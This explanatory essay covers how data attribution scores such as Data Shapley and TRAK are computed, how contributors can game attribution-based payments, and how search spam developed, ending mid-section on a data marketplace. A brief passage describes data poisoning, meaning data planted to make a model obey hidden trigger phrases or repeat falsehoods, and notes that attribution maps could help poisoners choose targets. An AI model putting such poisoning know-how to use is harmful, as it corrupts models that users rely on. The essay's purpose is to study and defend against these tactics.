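# How data contributors behave once their influence on AI models can be measured

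## How a contributor's influence on a model is measured

Data attribution is any method that estimates how much a piece of data influenced an AI model or one of its outputs. Researchers have used it to explain odd predictions and to find mislabelled examples. AI models depend on writing, music, images and judgements that other people supply, and data attribution can also help a company decide which of those people to pay, credit or ask for permission.

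Here, a contributor is a person or organisation whose data, writing, music or ratings a model learns from or consults. The developer is the company or group that trains and runs the model. An attribution score is the number that an attribution method gives to a piece of data or to a contributor. A contributor who learns that a score determines a payment can supply better data or look for another way to raise the score. How easy it is to raise the score without supplying better data depends on what the score measures and how accurately.

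### Three routes into a model

Data shapes a language model's behaviour either as training data or as text supplied while the model answers (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*). During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its outputs, so that the model predicts the training data better. After training, the model no longer uses the training documents themselves. Each one leaves a slight change spread across the parameters and mixed with the changes from every other document.

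Retrieval lets documents influence a model's answers without changing its parameters. When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. A web page gains influence this way as soon as the system can find it, and loses it when the page disappears.

Human ratings are a third way for contributors to influence a model. Developers ask people to grade or compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers people preferred. Raters help determine which behaviours the model keeps, even if they never write text for it to imitate. Ratings are a kind of training data, so methods for measuring the influence of training data apply to them in principle.

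A retrieved document's influence is easy to check by running the question again without the document and comparing the answers. The equivalent check for a training document is to retrain the whole model without it. Most of the methods below are designed to avoid that expense.

### Leave-one-out and Data Shapley

The most direct measure, leave-one-out, is how much worse a model would perform without a contributor's data. If V(S) is the performance of a model trained on a set S of contributions, such as its accuracy on a test set, and D is the full set, then contributor i's score is V(D) − V(D without i). Scoring n contributors takes n + 1 training runs. The main weakness of this method is that two contributors with the same data both score zero, because removing either one changes nothing.

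Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, rejected leave-one-out as a basis for fair payment and proposed Data Shapley, which adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. They set three conditions. A contribution that never changes performance, whatever data it joins, must receive nothing. Two contributions that always add the same amount must receive the same. And where performance is a sum of separate scores, say one for each test question, a contribution's value must be the sum of its values for those scores. Only one formula meets all three conditions, apart from a constant multiplier. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, give it in the form that is easiest to picture. Let the contributors join one at a time, in every possible order, and average what contributor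 i adds on arrival:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[V(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - V(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

The sum runs over all n! orders π, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of contributors who joined before i in that order.

A small example shows the formula at work. Contributors A and B hold the same data, worth 6 whether one of them supplies it or both do. C holds different data worth 4, and the values add, so the full set is worth 10. There are six orders:

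| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Data Shapley therefore assigns 3 to A, 3 to B and 4 to C, for the full total of 10. Leave-one-out assigns 0 to both A and B and 4 to C, which leaves 6 unassigned even though the model depends on the data that A and B share.

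The example also shows that, however the money is divided, contributors' individual scores cannot predict the effect of every departure. A's score is 3, but the developer loses nothing if only A leaves, because B still supplies the data. The leave-one-out scores sum to 0, but the developer loses 6 if both leave. *GRASP* (2026), a proposal for attribution over large training sets, starts from this difficulty because real collections of text contain many near-duplicates and overlapping sources whose effects interact.

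Three contributors require eight values of V, one for each possible set. In general, n contributors require 2 to the power n values, which rules out exact calculation for any real dataset. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orders of contributions and stopped working through each order once further additions barely changed performance. They tried the method on patient records from 22 British health centres, and the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients who were later diagnosed did not differ significantly in age from those who were not. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that this mismatch explained the negative value. The result does not imply that Nottingham kept bad records, because a contribution's Shapley value depends on the other contributions, the learning algorithm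 and the test used.

### Influence functions and TRAK

Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. Instead of deleting a training example, the analyst asks how a model's output would respond if the example counted very slightly more in training. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, write the score of training example $z_i$ for an output f, up to a choice of sign, as

$$\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

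The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The right-hand gradient describes how training on the example changes the parameters, and the left-hand one describes which parameter changes would alter the output in question. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a large number when they point in the same direction. The inverse of H, which sits between them, corrects for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (the error that training reduces).

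This approximation works very well for simple models such as linear and logistic regression, but it can be poor for deep neural networks because its underlying assumptions fail. The other option in 2023 was datamodels, a method that involves training thousands of models on random subsets of the data and fitting scores to the results. It was accurate, but few could afford to train that many models.

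TRAK falls between the two. It treats the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters, with each example's gradient as that example's list of features. It shortens these very long lists by random projection, multiplying them by a random matrix in a way that roughly preserves their similarities. It then applies a known shortcut for estimating leave-one-out effects in logistic regression and averages the results over a few trained models. On an image task and a language task, Park and colleagues found TRAK as accurate as datamodels in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time.

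The methods that scale still rely on comparing gradients, with or without corrections, according to *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for these methods. Attacks on TRAK exploit the contributor's control over one side of that comparison.

### Counting citations

For retrieved documents, a much cruder measure is the number of times an AI assistant names or links to a source. This count requires no access to the model, and site owners can already track it in commercial dashboards.

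An assistant can cite a page that supports an answer it would have given anyway, so a citation does not show that the source influenced the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates contributive attribution, which concerns how training data shaped a model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output. The paper cites work on tracing facts in which the influential training passages did not state the fact at all, and helped only by teaching the model which kinds of names go with which relations. A citation may also be worth little to a publisher because, as Wührl and colleagues point out, a user satisfied with the answer has no need to visit the source.

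### How far the scores can be trusted

Park and colleagues also proposed what became the standard accuracy test, the linear datamodeling score. The tester retrains the model on many random subsets of the data, predicts each result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset, and computes the rank correlation between predictions and results. A correlation of 1 means that the scores put the outcomes in exactly the right order; 0 means that they are useless. Most of the methods that scale to large models land well below the middle. In *Bergson* (2026), Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues ran four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, against 400 retrained copies:

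| Method | How it works | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | differentiates through the entire training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | approximates the run in a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | influence function at one saved state of the model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The more accurate methods are generally less convenient to use. TrackStar handles very large datasets best. MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate states of the training run, which developers seldom release, so outsiders checking a developer's figures usually have to use less accurate methods.

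MAGIC's near-perfect result is also limited to predictions about one particular training run. Training involves chance, in the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples, so the same data can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, note that no attribution method can predict this part of the variation from the data. They therefore fix every random choice and ask what that run would have produced from slightly different data. This approach suits claims about an existing model but is less suitable for judging what a dataset is worth in general, because a contributor might score high in one run and low in the next.

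Chance in training affects some models' outputs much more than others'. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) divided the variance in outputs due to chance by the variance due to the choice of training data. The typical ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a language-understanding task and 0.39 for GPT-2. By their formula, even perfect attribution scores would correlate with the results of single retrainings at only about 0.48 for the image classifier, compared with about 0.92 and 0.85 for the two language tasks. Averaging over five retrainings would raise the image classifier's ceiling only to about 0.77 and require five times as much computation.

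Attribution looks even less reliable in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. This is also the setting closest to human ratings. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) compared two attribution scores, one based on the direction of gradients and the other only on their size, across three training runs with identical settings. It found that each score beat chance in two of the three runs, but not the same two. Using new text from the same trained model reversed one of these results.

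Ordinary training settings also affect how accurate the scores are. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked scores for a Llama model with one billion parameters against true leave-one-out effects. With their improved method, the correlation was 0.67 when the model learned in very small steps and 0.28 when the steps were twelve times larger. A repeatable score is also not necessarily the right one. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, observes that two methods can each produce repeatable rankings and still disagree with each other because they define influence differently.

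Another problem with Data Shapley is that someone must choose V. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) varied choices on which careful analysts could differ. One was how to score a model trained on only a handful of examples, which never happens in practice but which the formula requires. On a dataset of credit records, that choice alone could shift the median data point's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by fifteen times the average. They also showed that whoever computes the values has an opportunity to cheat, as contributors do, because they can easily search the defensible options for the one that most favours a chosen group.

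Whoever controls the test set can also change the measured influence of training data. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to test examples, as a data holder might do to protect privacy. The values of the training examples shrank towards zero and fewer of them stayed positive, even though the training data had not changed. The experiments used nearest-neighbour classifiers, a simple kind of model for which exact Shapley values are practical to compute, so the size of the effect in a language model is unknown.

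*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that TRAK's linear approximation introduces substantial error but still keeps highly influential examples distinguishable from uninfluential ones, provided the compression is not too severe. Such scores are reasonable for roughly sorting examples by influence, but there is little evidence that they are precise enough to divide a royalty pool to the cent.

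The evidence is thinner for large models, although the computing obstacles have shrunk quickly. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By September 2026, Liu and colleagues could run several methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, but this tested only speed, on 512 training sequences. Their accuracy test, in which they removed 50 sequences one at a time and retrained, only covered models with up to 7 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues report a somewhat encouraging result at that size. Filtering out the tenth of training tokens that MAGIC rated most influential for a model's knowledge of biosecurity raised its error on that subject by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth.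 Wührl and colleagues still call attribution for large language models "largely unsolved", and add that commercial services do not disclose their training data, which outsiders would need to attempt attribution.

### When a score carries a reward

Every accuracy figure above comes from data whose creators had no stake in the score. Paying contributors for their measured influence brings in people who manipulate the measurement, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that attribution research rarely considers them.

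In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once an authority uses them for control. The popular form of this observation, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. While nobody pays for influence scores, a high score is decent evidence of useful data, because hardly anyone has tried to get one in another way. Once each point earns money, contributors can compare how hard it is to gain a point by honestly improving their data with how hard it is by duplicating data, tailoring text to the measure, or using some other trick. If a trick is easier, contributors will use it, and the old correlation between score and usefulness will no longer hold for the data they submit.

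A scheme that pays for measured influence can do damage even when contributors act in good faith. Matlin and colleagues stress that past contribution differs from future value, because material that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, while neglected material can become useful later. Such a scheme encourages honest contributors to produce more of whatever mattered last time, which the model may already have learned.

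Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if each party does best by acting honestly under it. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Under a comparable rule for data, contributors would do best by submitting their genuine data once, under one name. The three Shapley conditions don't guarantee this, because they govern how to divide value among a given list of contributors, not whether the list is genuine. If B in the example had merely copied A's file, B would still receive 3. False-name splitting, in which one contributor appears under several identities, exploits the same loophole.

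Data poisoning is different from gaming a score. It means contributing data intended to make a model behave in a way its developer does not want, such as repeating a falsehood or obeying a hidden trigger phrase. Someone gaming a score would be content if the score rose and the model stayed the same. A poisoner needs the model to change, and may not want a high score because it draws attention to the data. Gaming takes money from the developer and honest contributors, whereas poisoning harms the model's users.

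Attribution can help both developers and poisoners. Ghorbani and Zou found that deliberately mislabelled examples, a simple form of poison, tended to rank lowest by Shapley value, so a developer can look for them there. Matlin and colleagues warn that a poisoner could use a map of which sources support which abilities to choose targets. If payment depends on the score, a developer could also end up paying for poisoned data that scores well.

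How strongly a particular scheme tempts its contributors depends on the answers to four questions.

- What does the score measure? A count of citations, a match between gradients and a change in test accuracy each leave different things for a contributor to fake.
- Who can see it? A contributor who sees the score after every change can experiment until it rises. One who receives a single payment a year learns very little from it.
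- What does a higher score pay? Wührl and colleagues list income, reputation and the advancement of a cause among the motives of people who publish. For someone promoting a cause, influence over the model is payment enough, and a developer cannot remove that temptation by cutting the fee.
- What does faking cost? The bill may include producing the material, acquiring extra identities, computing the right changes and risking exclusion. Gaming is worthwhile as long as the next point of score costs less to fake than it brings in, and less than it would cost to earn.

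## Web search ranking: from link farms to content farms

Web search offers the longest record of how people behave when a measure of their influence becomes public and valuable. The contributors are site owners. A search engine scores their pages, and those near the top of the results get readers, who bring sales or advertising income. Search engine optimization (SEO), the trade of raising a page's rank, is the forerunner of today's optimization for AI answers. Some SEO is honest, such as making pages faster and using words that readers search for, which Google endorsed in *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012).

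### Why a link counts as a vote

Early search engines mostly matched the words of a query against the words on a page, which the page's owner chose. In 1998, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, by Brin and Page, described the consequences. Only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself among the top ten results for its own name. Site owners had abused any text that visitors did not see, such as descriptions in a page's code, and numerous companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit.

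Brin and Page's own engine, Google, drew on evidence that the page's owner did not write. Their score, PageRank, treats a link from one page to another as a citation. People seldom link to pages they think worthless, so a page with many incoming links is probably worth reading. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and a page with many outgoing links divides its vote among them. With the scores scaled to shares of a total, the formula is

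$$PR(A) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of outgoing links on page T, and N is the total number of pages. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. Brin and Page wrote the first term without dividing by N, which makes every score N times larger but doesn't change the ranking.

Brin and Page explained the PageRank formula with an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random. At each step the surfer follows a link with probability 0.85, and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there.

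### Link farms and paid links

The random jump gives every page a score of 0.15/N merely for existing. Anyone who can create pages can therefore create votes. Suppose a site owner sets up 100 pages that nobody else links to, and each of them links only to page A. A's score becomes

$$\frac{0.15}{N} + 100 \times 0.85 \times \frac{0.15}{N} = \frac{12.9}{N}$$

This is 86 times the score of a page with no incoming links, although only A's owner has endorsed it. The trick is a form of false-name splitting, since one owner poses as 100 independent endorsers.

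By 2004 such manipulation had increased dramatically and was degrading search results, according to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2004), in *Web Spam Taxonomy*. A year later, in *Link Spam Alliances* (2005), they worked out the best layout for a link farm, a group of pages that exists to raise the score of a target page. The target should link back to its helpers. About 72% of the score it passes out (0.85 × 0.85) then returns to it, and goes round again. Two farm owners can do better still if their targets link only to each other. Their formulas give these scores for farms of 100 helper pages:

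| Arrangement | Target's score | Multiple of an unlinked page |
|---|---|---|
| No incoming links | 0.15/N | 1 |
| 100 helpers link to the target | 12.9/N | 86 |
| The target also links back to them | 46.5/N | 310 |
| Two farms, with targets linked only to each other | 86/N each | 573 |

The alliance creates no extra score in total. It moves score from the helper pages, which nobody needs to find, to the two targets.

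Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list domain registration, hosting, hardware and time as the expenses that limit the size of a link farm. A link from an established page can be a cheaper substitute. If it passes on a thousand times the score of a page with no inbound links, it can replace a thousand such pages in a farm. This explains why people planted links on unmoderated bulletin boards and why a market in paid links developed.

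Brin and Page had already written that deliberately misleading the system could become nearly impossible if the surfer's random jumps led only to a chosen page or group of pages. The 100 helpers above would then score zero and have no score to pass on. But somebody would have to choose the trusted pages, and an honest new site would also score zero until a path of links from one of those pages reached it.

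The best-known case of bought influence involved J.C. Penney, a large, respectable American department store. In February 2011 David Segal of The New York Times reported that Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". An SEO specialist working with the newspaper found links to Penney's site on 2,015 pages, many of them on sites unrelated to its goods. Penney denied having authorised the links and dismissed its SEO firm. After the newspaper presented its evidence, Google manually demoted the site. Penney's average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February. The penalty was severe, but Google's automatic systems had not stopped the scheme from working through the Christmas shopping season.

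### Demand Media and Panda

Content farms instead published huge numbers of cheap pages, each aimed at something people were already searching for. The best known was Demand Media, an American company founded in 2006. According to Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?*, which cites a report in Wired, its software took search terms from data the company bought in bulk from search engines, internet providers and marketing firms. The software then weighed the advertising value of possible topics. Staff checked the resulting titles and passed them to freelance writers. The company typically paid about $15 per article and assigned only articles it expected to earn back their cost, according to Nieman Lab, a journalism research site.

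MediaShift (2010) reported that by July 2010 Demand Media's main site, eHow, held 2 million items and reached more than 59 million people a month in the United States. The company's revenue that year was $253 million. Fortune (2011) observed that for every useful guide to wedding showers there was an odd one, such as how to put on a Speedo. Demand Media's chief executive rejected the label "content farm", and the distinction is hard to make, because good reference publishers also write about what people want to know. Demand Media differed in how little it could afford to spend on each answer. An article earned back its cost if it ranked well enough to attract readers, whether or not it was the best answer available.

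Google responded on 24 February 2011 with a ranking change that became known as Panda. It demoted sites that copied material or offered little of use, and promoted those with original reporting, research and analysis. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of American queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). Google checked the demoted sites against those that users had blocked through a browser extension. Panda affected 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains, even though Google had not used the blocking data to build it.

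In April 2011, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began, in some cases, to use data on sites that users had blocked to rank results (Google, 2011). This data was probably a useful signal, but using it made blocking a weaker independent check on later changes. It also gave unscrupulous site owners a reason to get their rivals blocked. When Google extended Panda to other languages in August, the change typically affected 6–9% of queries (Google, *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011).

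Demand Media reported a 20% fall in visits from search engines. Its share of the traffic leaving Google fell 40% between the start of the year and mid-April, according to SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?*. A small change in rank across millions of pages had a large effect on a business with thin margins.

### From cheap writers to automatic text

Software eventually made even the $15 fee unnecessary. Google already treated automatically generated text as spam if its main purpose was to manipulate rankings, but it could not always tell whether software or a person had written a poor page. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) therefore replaced the rule with one against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, whether by people, software or both. Offending sites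 can fall in the results or disappear from them. If staff impose the penalty by hand, the site's owner receives a notice and can ask for a review.

The same announcement banned two ways of acquiring a reputation without earning it. One is buying a lapsed domain, such as that of a former medical site, and filling it with casino pages that benefit from the old site's reputation. The other, known as parasite SEO, is paying a respected site to host pages that it barely supervises.

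Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update* reported that Google expected the changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. Swipe Insight's *Four Major Trends from Google's March Core & Spam Updates* (2024) reported that Google later put the reduction at 45%. Both figures are Google's assessments of its own product.

### Whether search results got worse

The most detailed independent evidence concerns product reviews. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues repeatedly ran 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" between August 2022 and September 2023, saving the top 20 results each time. They covered Bing, DuckDuckGo and Google, whose results they obtained through the privacy service Startpage. As their main marker of commercial motive, they used affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader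 clicks through or buys.

Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of Google's results and 42% of Bing's, against 2.35% of a large sample of popular web pages. That contrast exaggerates the problem, because people searching for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews often carry such links. A fairer baseline is a simple research engine that matches words and ignores links between pages, which returned affiliate pages 18% of the time for the same queries, although from a smaller collection. Higher-ranked pages also had, on average, more affiliate links and more repetitive wording, but this does not show that either feature causes a page to rank well.

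The study spanned eleven substantial Google updates. Spam sites often disappeared soon after an update, and the number of affiliate links in Google's results fell, then gradually rose again before the next update. Over the whole period, affiliate spam in Google's results decreased somewhat, but the vocabulary of results on all three engines became more repetitive. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that neither search engines nor spammers were winning outright.

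Later evidence is similar. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that three general ranking updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the sites Google returned. The study also followed 375 queries for which Google had once displayed a warning about low-quality results. After the warnings disappeared, many of these queries still produced poor results.

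This evidence doesn't settle whether Google is worse than it was in, say, 2005. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), which compared three engines on 1,467 coding queries from a single month, notes that there are no reliable long-run measurements of search quality. It is also impossible to observe what the results would have looked like without penalties. The best support for the view that penalties kept search useful is that spam sites are short-lived and appear less often in results after updates. Google, which announces its major updates, also had less spam than Bing. Of the sites that appeared most often in product results, 9% of Google's were spam, compared with 23% of Bing's.

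### The cost to honest publishers

Penalties also affected people who had done nothing wrong. After Panda, site owners complained that pages copied from their sites now ranked above the originals, and Google publicly asked for examples to help it detect copying, according to the archived Wikipedia article *Google Panda*.

Ranking also changed what respectable publishers produced. Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were the most common newcomers among the leading sites in their data, and took this as a hint that a low-quality review section had become a lucrative way to support a magazine's main work. Publishers who add such a section are responding to search rankings much as Demand Media did, even if the rest of their journalism is sound.

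Google's rule against parasite SEO made public the dispute over what counts as legitimate publishing. News publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews were ordinary sources of income, and that one reviewer's decision could remove a section from search almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law regulating the largest online platforms. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google replied that sites must not be able to pay for a better ranking, and that a German court had already found its policy reasonable and consistently applied.

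Google nevertheless gave way in part. On 30 August 2026 it stopped applying these manual demotions to searches made in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, to try to settle the case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). Google may instead rank the disputed section separately from the rest of the site. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares this to withdrawing a subsidy, since the section only stops benefiting from its host's reputation. This remedy is milder and arguably fairer, because it removes the unearned advantage without requiring Google to prove bad intent. It also works more slowly, and Google has not said how long the separation takes.

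### Why Google could keep responding

Google both scored sites and penalized them. Owners of demoted sites had few other sources of comparable traffic, and a site that lost its place on Google could no longer be worth running. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy results fell by almost 70%. Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether Bing had cracked down on these pages or Google's updates had driven them off the web.

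The same concentration of power leaves contributors dependent on one company to rank them fairly. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found that Google Search ranked its parent company's own services, including shopping comparison and flights, more favourably than those of others.

Secrecy also helped. The PageRank formula was public, but Google came to combine it with many other signals, whose details it did not publish and kept changing. In *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011), Google told publishers to stop fixating on Panda and on what they thought were Google's ranking signals. Outside firms now sell "authority" scores for websites, but Google says these scores don't correspond to any of its signals. Frequent updates also make experiments harder to interpret. In March 2026, Google released a spam update three days before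 a general one, so an owner whose traffic changed could not easily tell which update was responsible. Honest owners trying to repair their sites have the same difficulty.

Finally, Google could demote a site after catching it, so it did not have to recognise every trick in advance. The threat of losing future traffic works better on a company like J.C. Penney, which cannot abandon its name, than on operators of disposable sites. Bevendorff and colleagues found review sites that looked legitimate at first and later switched to mass-produced spam, and most of the spam sites they identified were defunct by the end of the study.

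A search engine can remove a page's influence by leaving it out of the next set of results, but a developer who discovers a manipulated document after training cannot remove its influence as quickly, and may already have paid its contributor.

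## Data Shapley: splitting and copying a dataset to be paid more

Like PageRank, which link farms exploit, Data Shapley can be gamed by one contributor posing as several. In the earlier example, A and B hold the same data, worth 6, and receive 3 each, while C receives 4 for different data. Now suppose A opens a second account and submits its file again. Three accounts hold the data worth 6, and only the first of them to join adds anything. Each is equally likely to be first, so each earns 2. A collects 4 from its two accounts, B's payment falls to 2, and C still gets 4. The model is no better, and A's extra money comes entirely from B.

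False names are an old problem in economics. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists studies of them in auctions, voting, file sharing and data sharing for machine learning. The problem is worse for data because data is free to copy and the value of one dataset depends on which others are present.

### Why copies pay

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies data with diminishing returns, where a contribution adds less to a large pool than to a small one. It assumes that a copy adds nothing to a pool that already contains the original. Under Data Shapley, a contributor's total payment then never falls as they add copies of their data. The first copy brings the largest gain, and the total approaches what the data would be worth if nobody else had contributed.

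Extra copies raise a contributor's payment because they make it more likely that one of them joins early, when the pool is small and the data still adds a lot. The first copy to join earns all the credit, and the rest earn nothing. With ten accounts, A in the example would collect ten elevenths of 6, or about 5.45. Adding more accounts would bring the total closer to the limit of 6.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with three contributors. One contributor's data adds 3 to the value of an empty pool, 2 on average to a pool with one other member, and 1 to a pool with both. Data Shapley weights these cases equally and pays 2. If the contributor also submits a copy under a second account, then in a random joining order the first of its two accounts joins an empty pool half the time, a pool with one other member a third of the time, and a pool with both a sixth of the time. The combined payment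 rises to 7/3, and with unlimited copies it would approach 3.

### Splitting a dataset without copying it

A contributor can also gain by splitting a dataset into parts that don't overlap. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with two contributors, A and B, whose data is worth nothing separately and 1 together. Data Shapley pays them 1/2 each. If A instead submits its data in two parts under different names, and the model needs both parts as well as B's data, then all three identities are indispensable and each gets 1/3, so A collects 2/3 for the same data.

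The general formula follows from the same reasoning. If n contributors are all indispensable, each receives 1/n. When one of them splits into k indispensable parts, there are n + k − 1 identities with equal shares, and the splitter holds k of them. Its new payment divided by its old one is

$$\frac{k/(n+k-1)}{1/n} = \frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

This is above 1 whenever n and k are both at least 2. Among ten contributors, splitting in two raises the splitter's share from 10% to about 18%. The relative gain grows with the number of contributors, because a small contributor mostly dilutes other people's shares when it splits.

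Real datasets are seldom all-or-nothing. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, give a condition under which splitting pays on average for ordinary data drawn from a single source. Let U(s) be the average performance of a model trained on s data points. Splitting pays if, for every s,

$$U(s+3) - 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) - U(s) > 0$$

A learning curve that rises steeply and then flattens smoothly satisfies this condition. Suppose the first batch of data adds 8 to a model's performance, the second 4, the third 2 and the fourth 1. A and B hold two batches each, so together they add 15 and receive 7.5 each. B's 7.5 is the average of the 12 it adds if it joins first and the 3 it adds if it joins second.

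If A registers its two batches under separate names, B joins between them a third of the time and adds only 6 when it does, less than its old average of 7.5. B's payment therefore drops to 7 and A's rises to 8. The gain is much smaller than in the all-or-nothing case, but A has not copied anything, and its two batches need not be more similar to each other than to B's data. If contributions simply add up, as C's did with the others' in the opening example, splitting them does not change the payments.

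### The impossibility theorem

Burnat and Davidson turn the all-or-nothing example into a theorem that no rule can both pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and ensure that nobody gains by splitting.

The proof uses the fact that a rule paying exact Shapley values has no discretion. When the operator of the scheme receives data from A and B, the rule must pay them 1/2 each. If A submits data through two accounts instead of one, the rule must pay 1/3 to each of the three accounts, so A earns 2/3 in total. Every set of data in the example is worth either 0 or 1, and adding data never lowers the value, so limiting the rule to such simple cases doesn't avoid the problem.

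The theorem applies when an operator pays exact Shapley values to whatever names contributors report. The operator can instead use a different formula, make extra names expensive, or base payments on something other than names.

### Banzhaf values and the cost of a name

The best-known alternative formula is the Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power. Data Shapley averages over orders of joining. The Banzhaf value averages what a contributor adds over all possible sets S of the other n − 1 contributors, and counts every set equally:

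$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S}\big[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

This amounts to tossing a coin to decide whether each other contributor is in the pool. If A has k copies, each copy adds something only when the other k − 1 are all absent, which happens with probability 1/2^(k−1), so the k copies together earn k/2^(k−1) times A's original payment. If A instead has k indispensable parts, each part adds something only when the other k − 1 are all present, which has the same probability, so the total payment is the same.

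| Names A uses for indispensable parts | Data Shapley gain, 2 contributors | Data Shapley gain, 10 contributors | Banzhaf gain, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 0.31 |

Under the Banzhaf value, a contributor who submits the same data under a second name earns nothing extra, and one who adds a third name loses money. Han and colleagues also considered slightly altered copies, which might escape detection. If each altered copy adds at most a small amount ε to a pool that already contains another, then a contributor with k extra copies earns at most (k + 1)ε more than they would with exact copies.

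But Banzhaf values need not add up to the money available. In the opening example, they start at 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. After A submits its copy, A's two accounts get 1.5 each, B gets 1.5 and C gets 4, for a total of 8.5. If the operator scales these payments up to distribute the full 10, A receives about 3.53, so copying is profitable again. In the all-or-nothing example, scaling up restores A's 2/3 exactly. Burnat and Davidson warn that scaling may remove the raw values' resistance to splitting.

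B also loses half its payment in the example, even with no scaling. A neither gains nor loses money by copying, but it can hurt a competitor by doing so.

Charging contributors for each extra name limits splitting under any formula. Suppose two indispensable contributors share $1,000 under Data Shapley. A gains $167 from the first extra name, $83 from the second and $50 from the third. If each extra name costs $60, A will stop after two. A fee would have to exceed $167 to deter even the first, and if it applied to every account, honest contributors would pay it too. Identity checks are a better deterrent because they barely inconvenience someone using one real name but make it much harder to sign up under five.

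### Paying less for similar data

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a market that discourages copying directly. A buyer, such as a logistics company, submits a forecasting problem and a bid for each gain in accuracy. The operator trains a model on the sellers' data, charges the buyer according to the improvement and estimates each seller's Shapley value. It then reduces each payment according to how closely that seller's data resembles everyone else's:

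$$\text{payment}_m = \text{Shapley}_m \times e^{-\lambda\,\sum_{j\neq m}\text{similarity}(m,\,j)}$$

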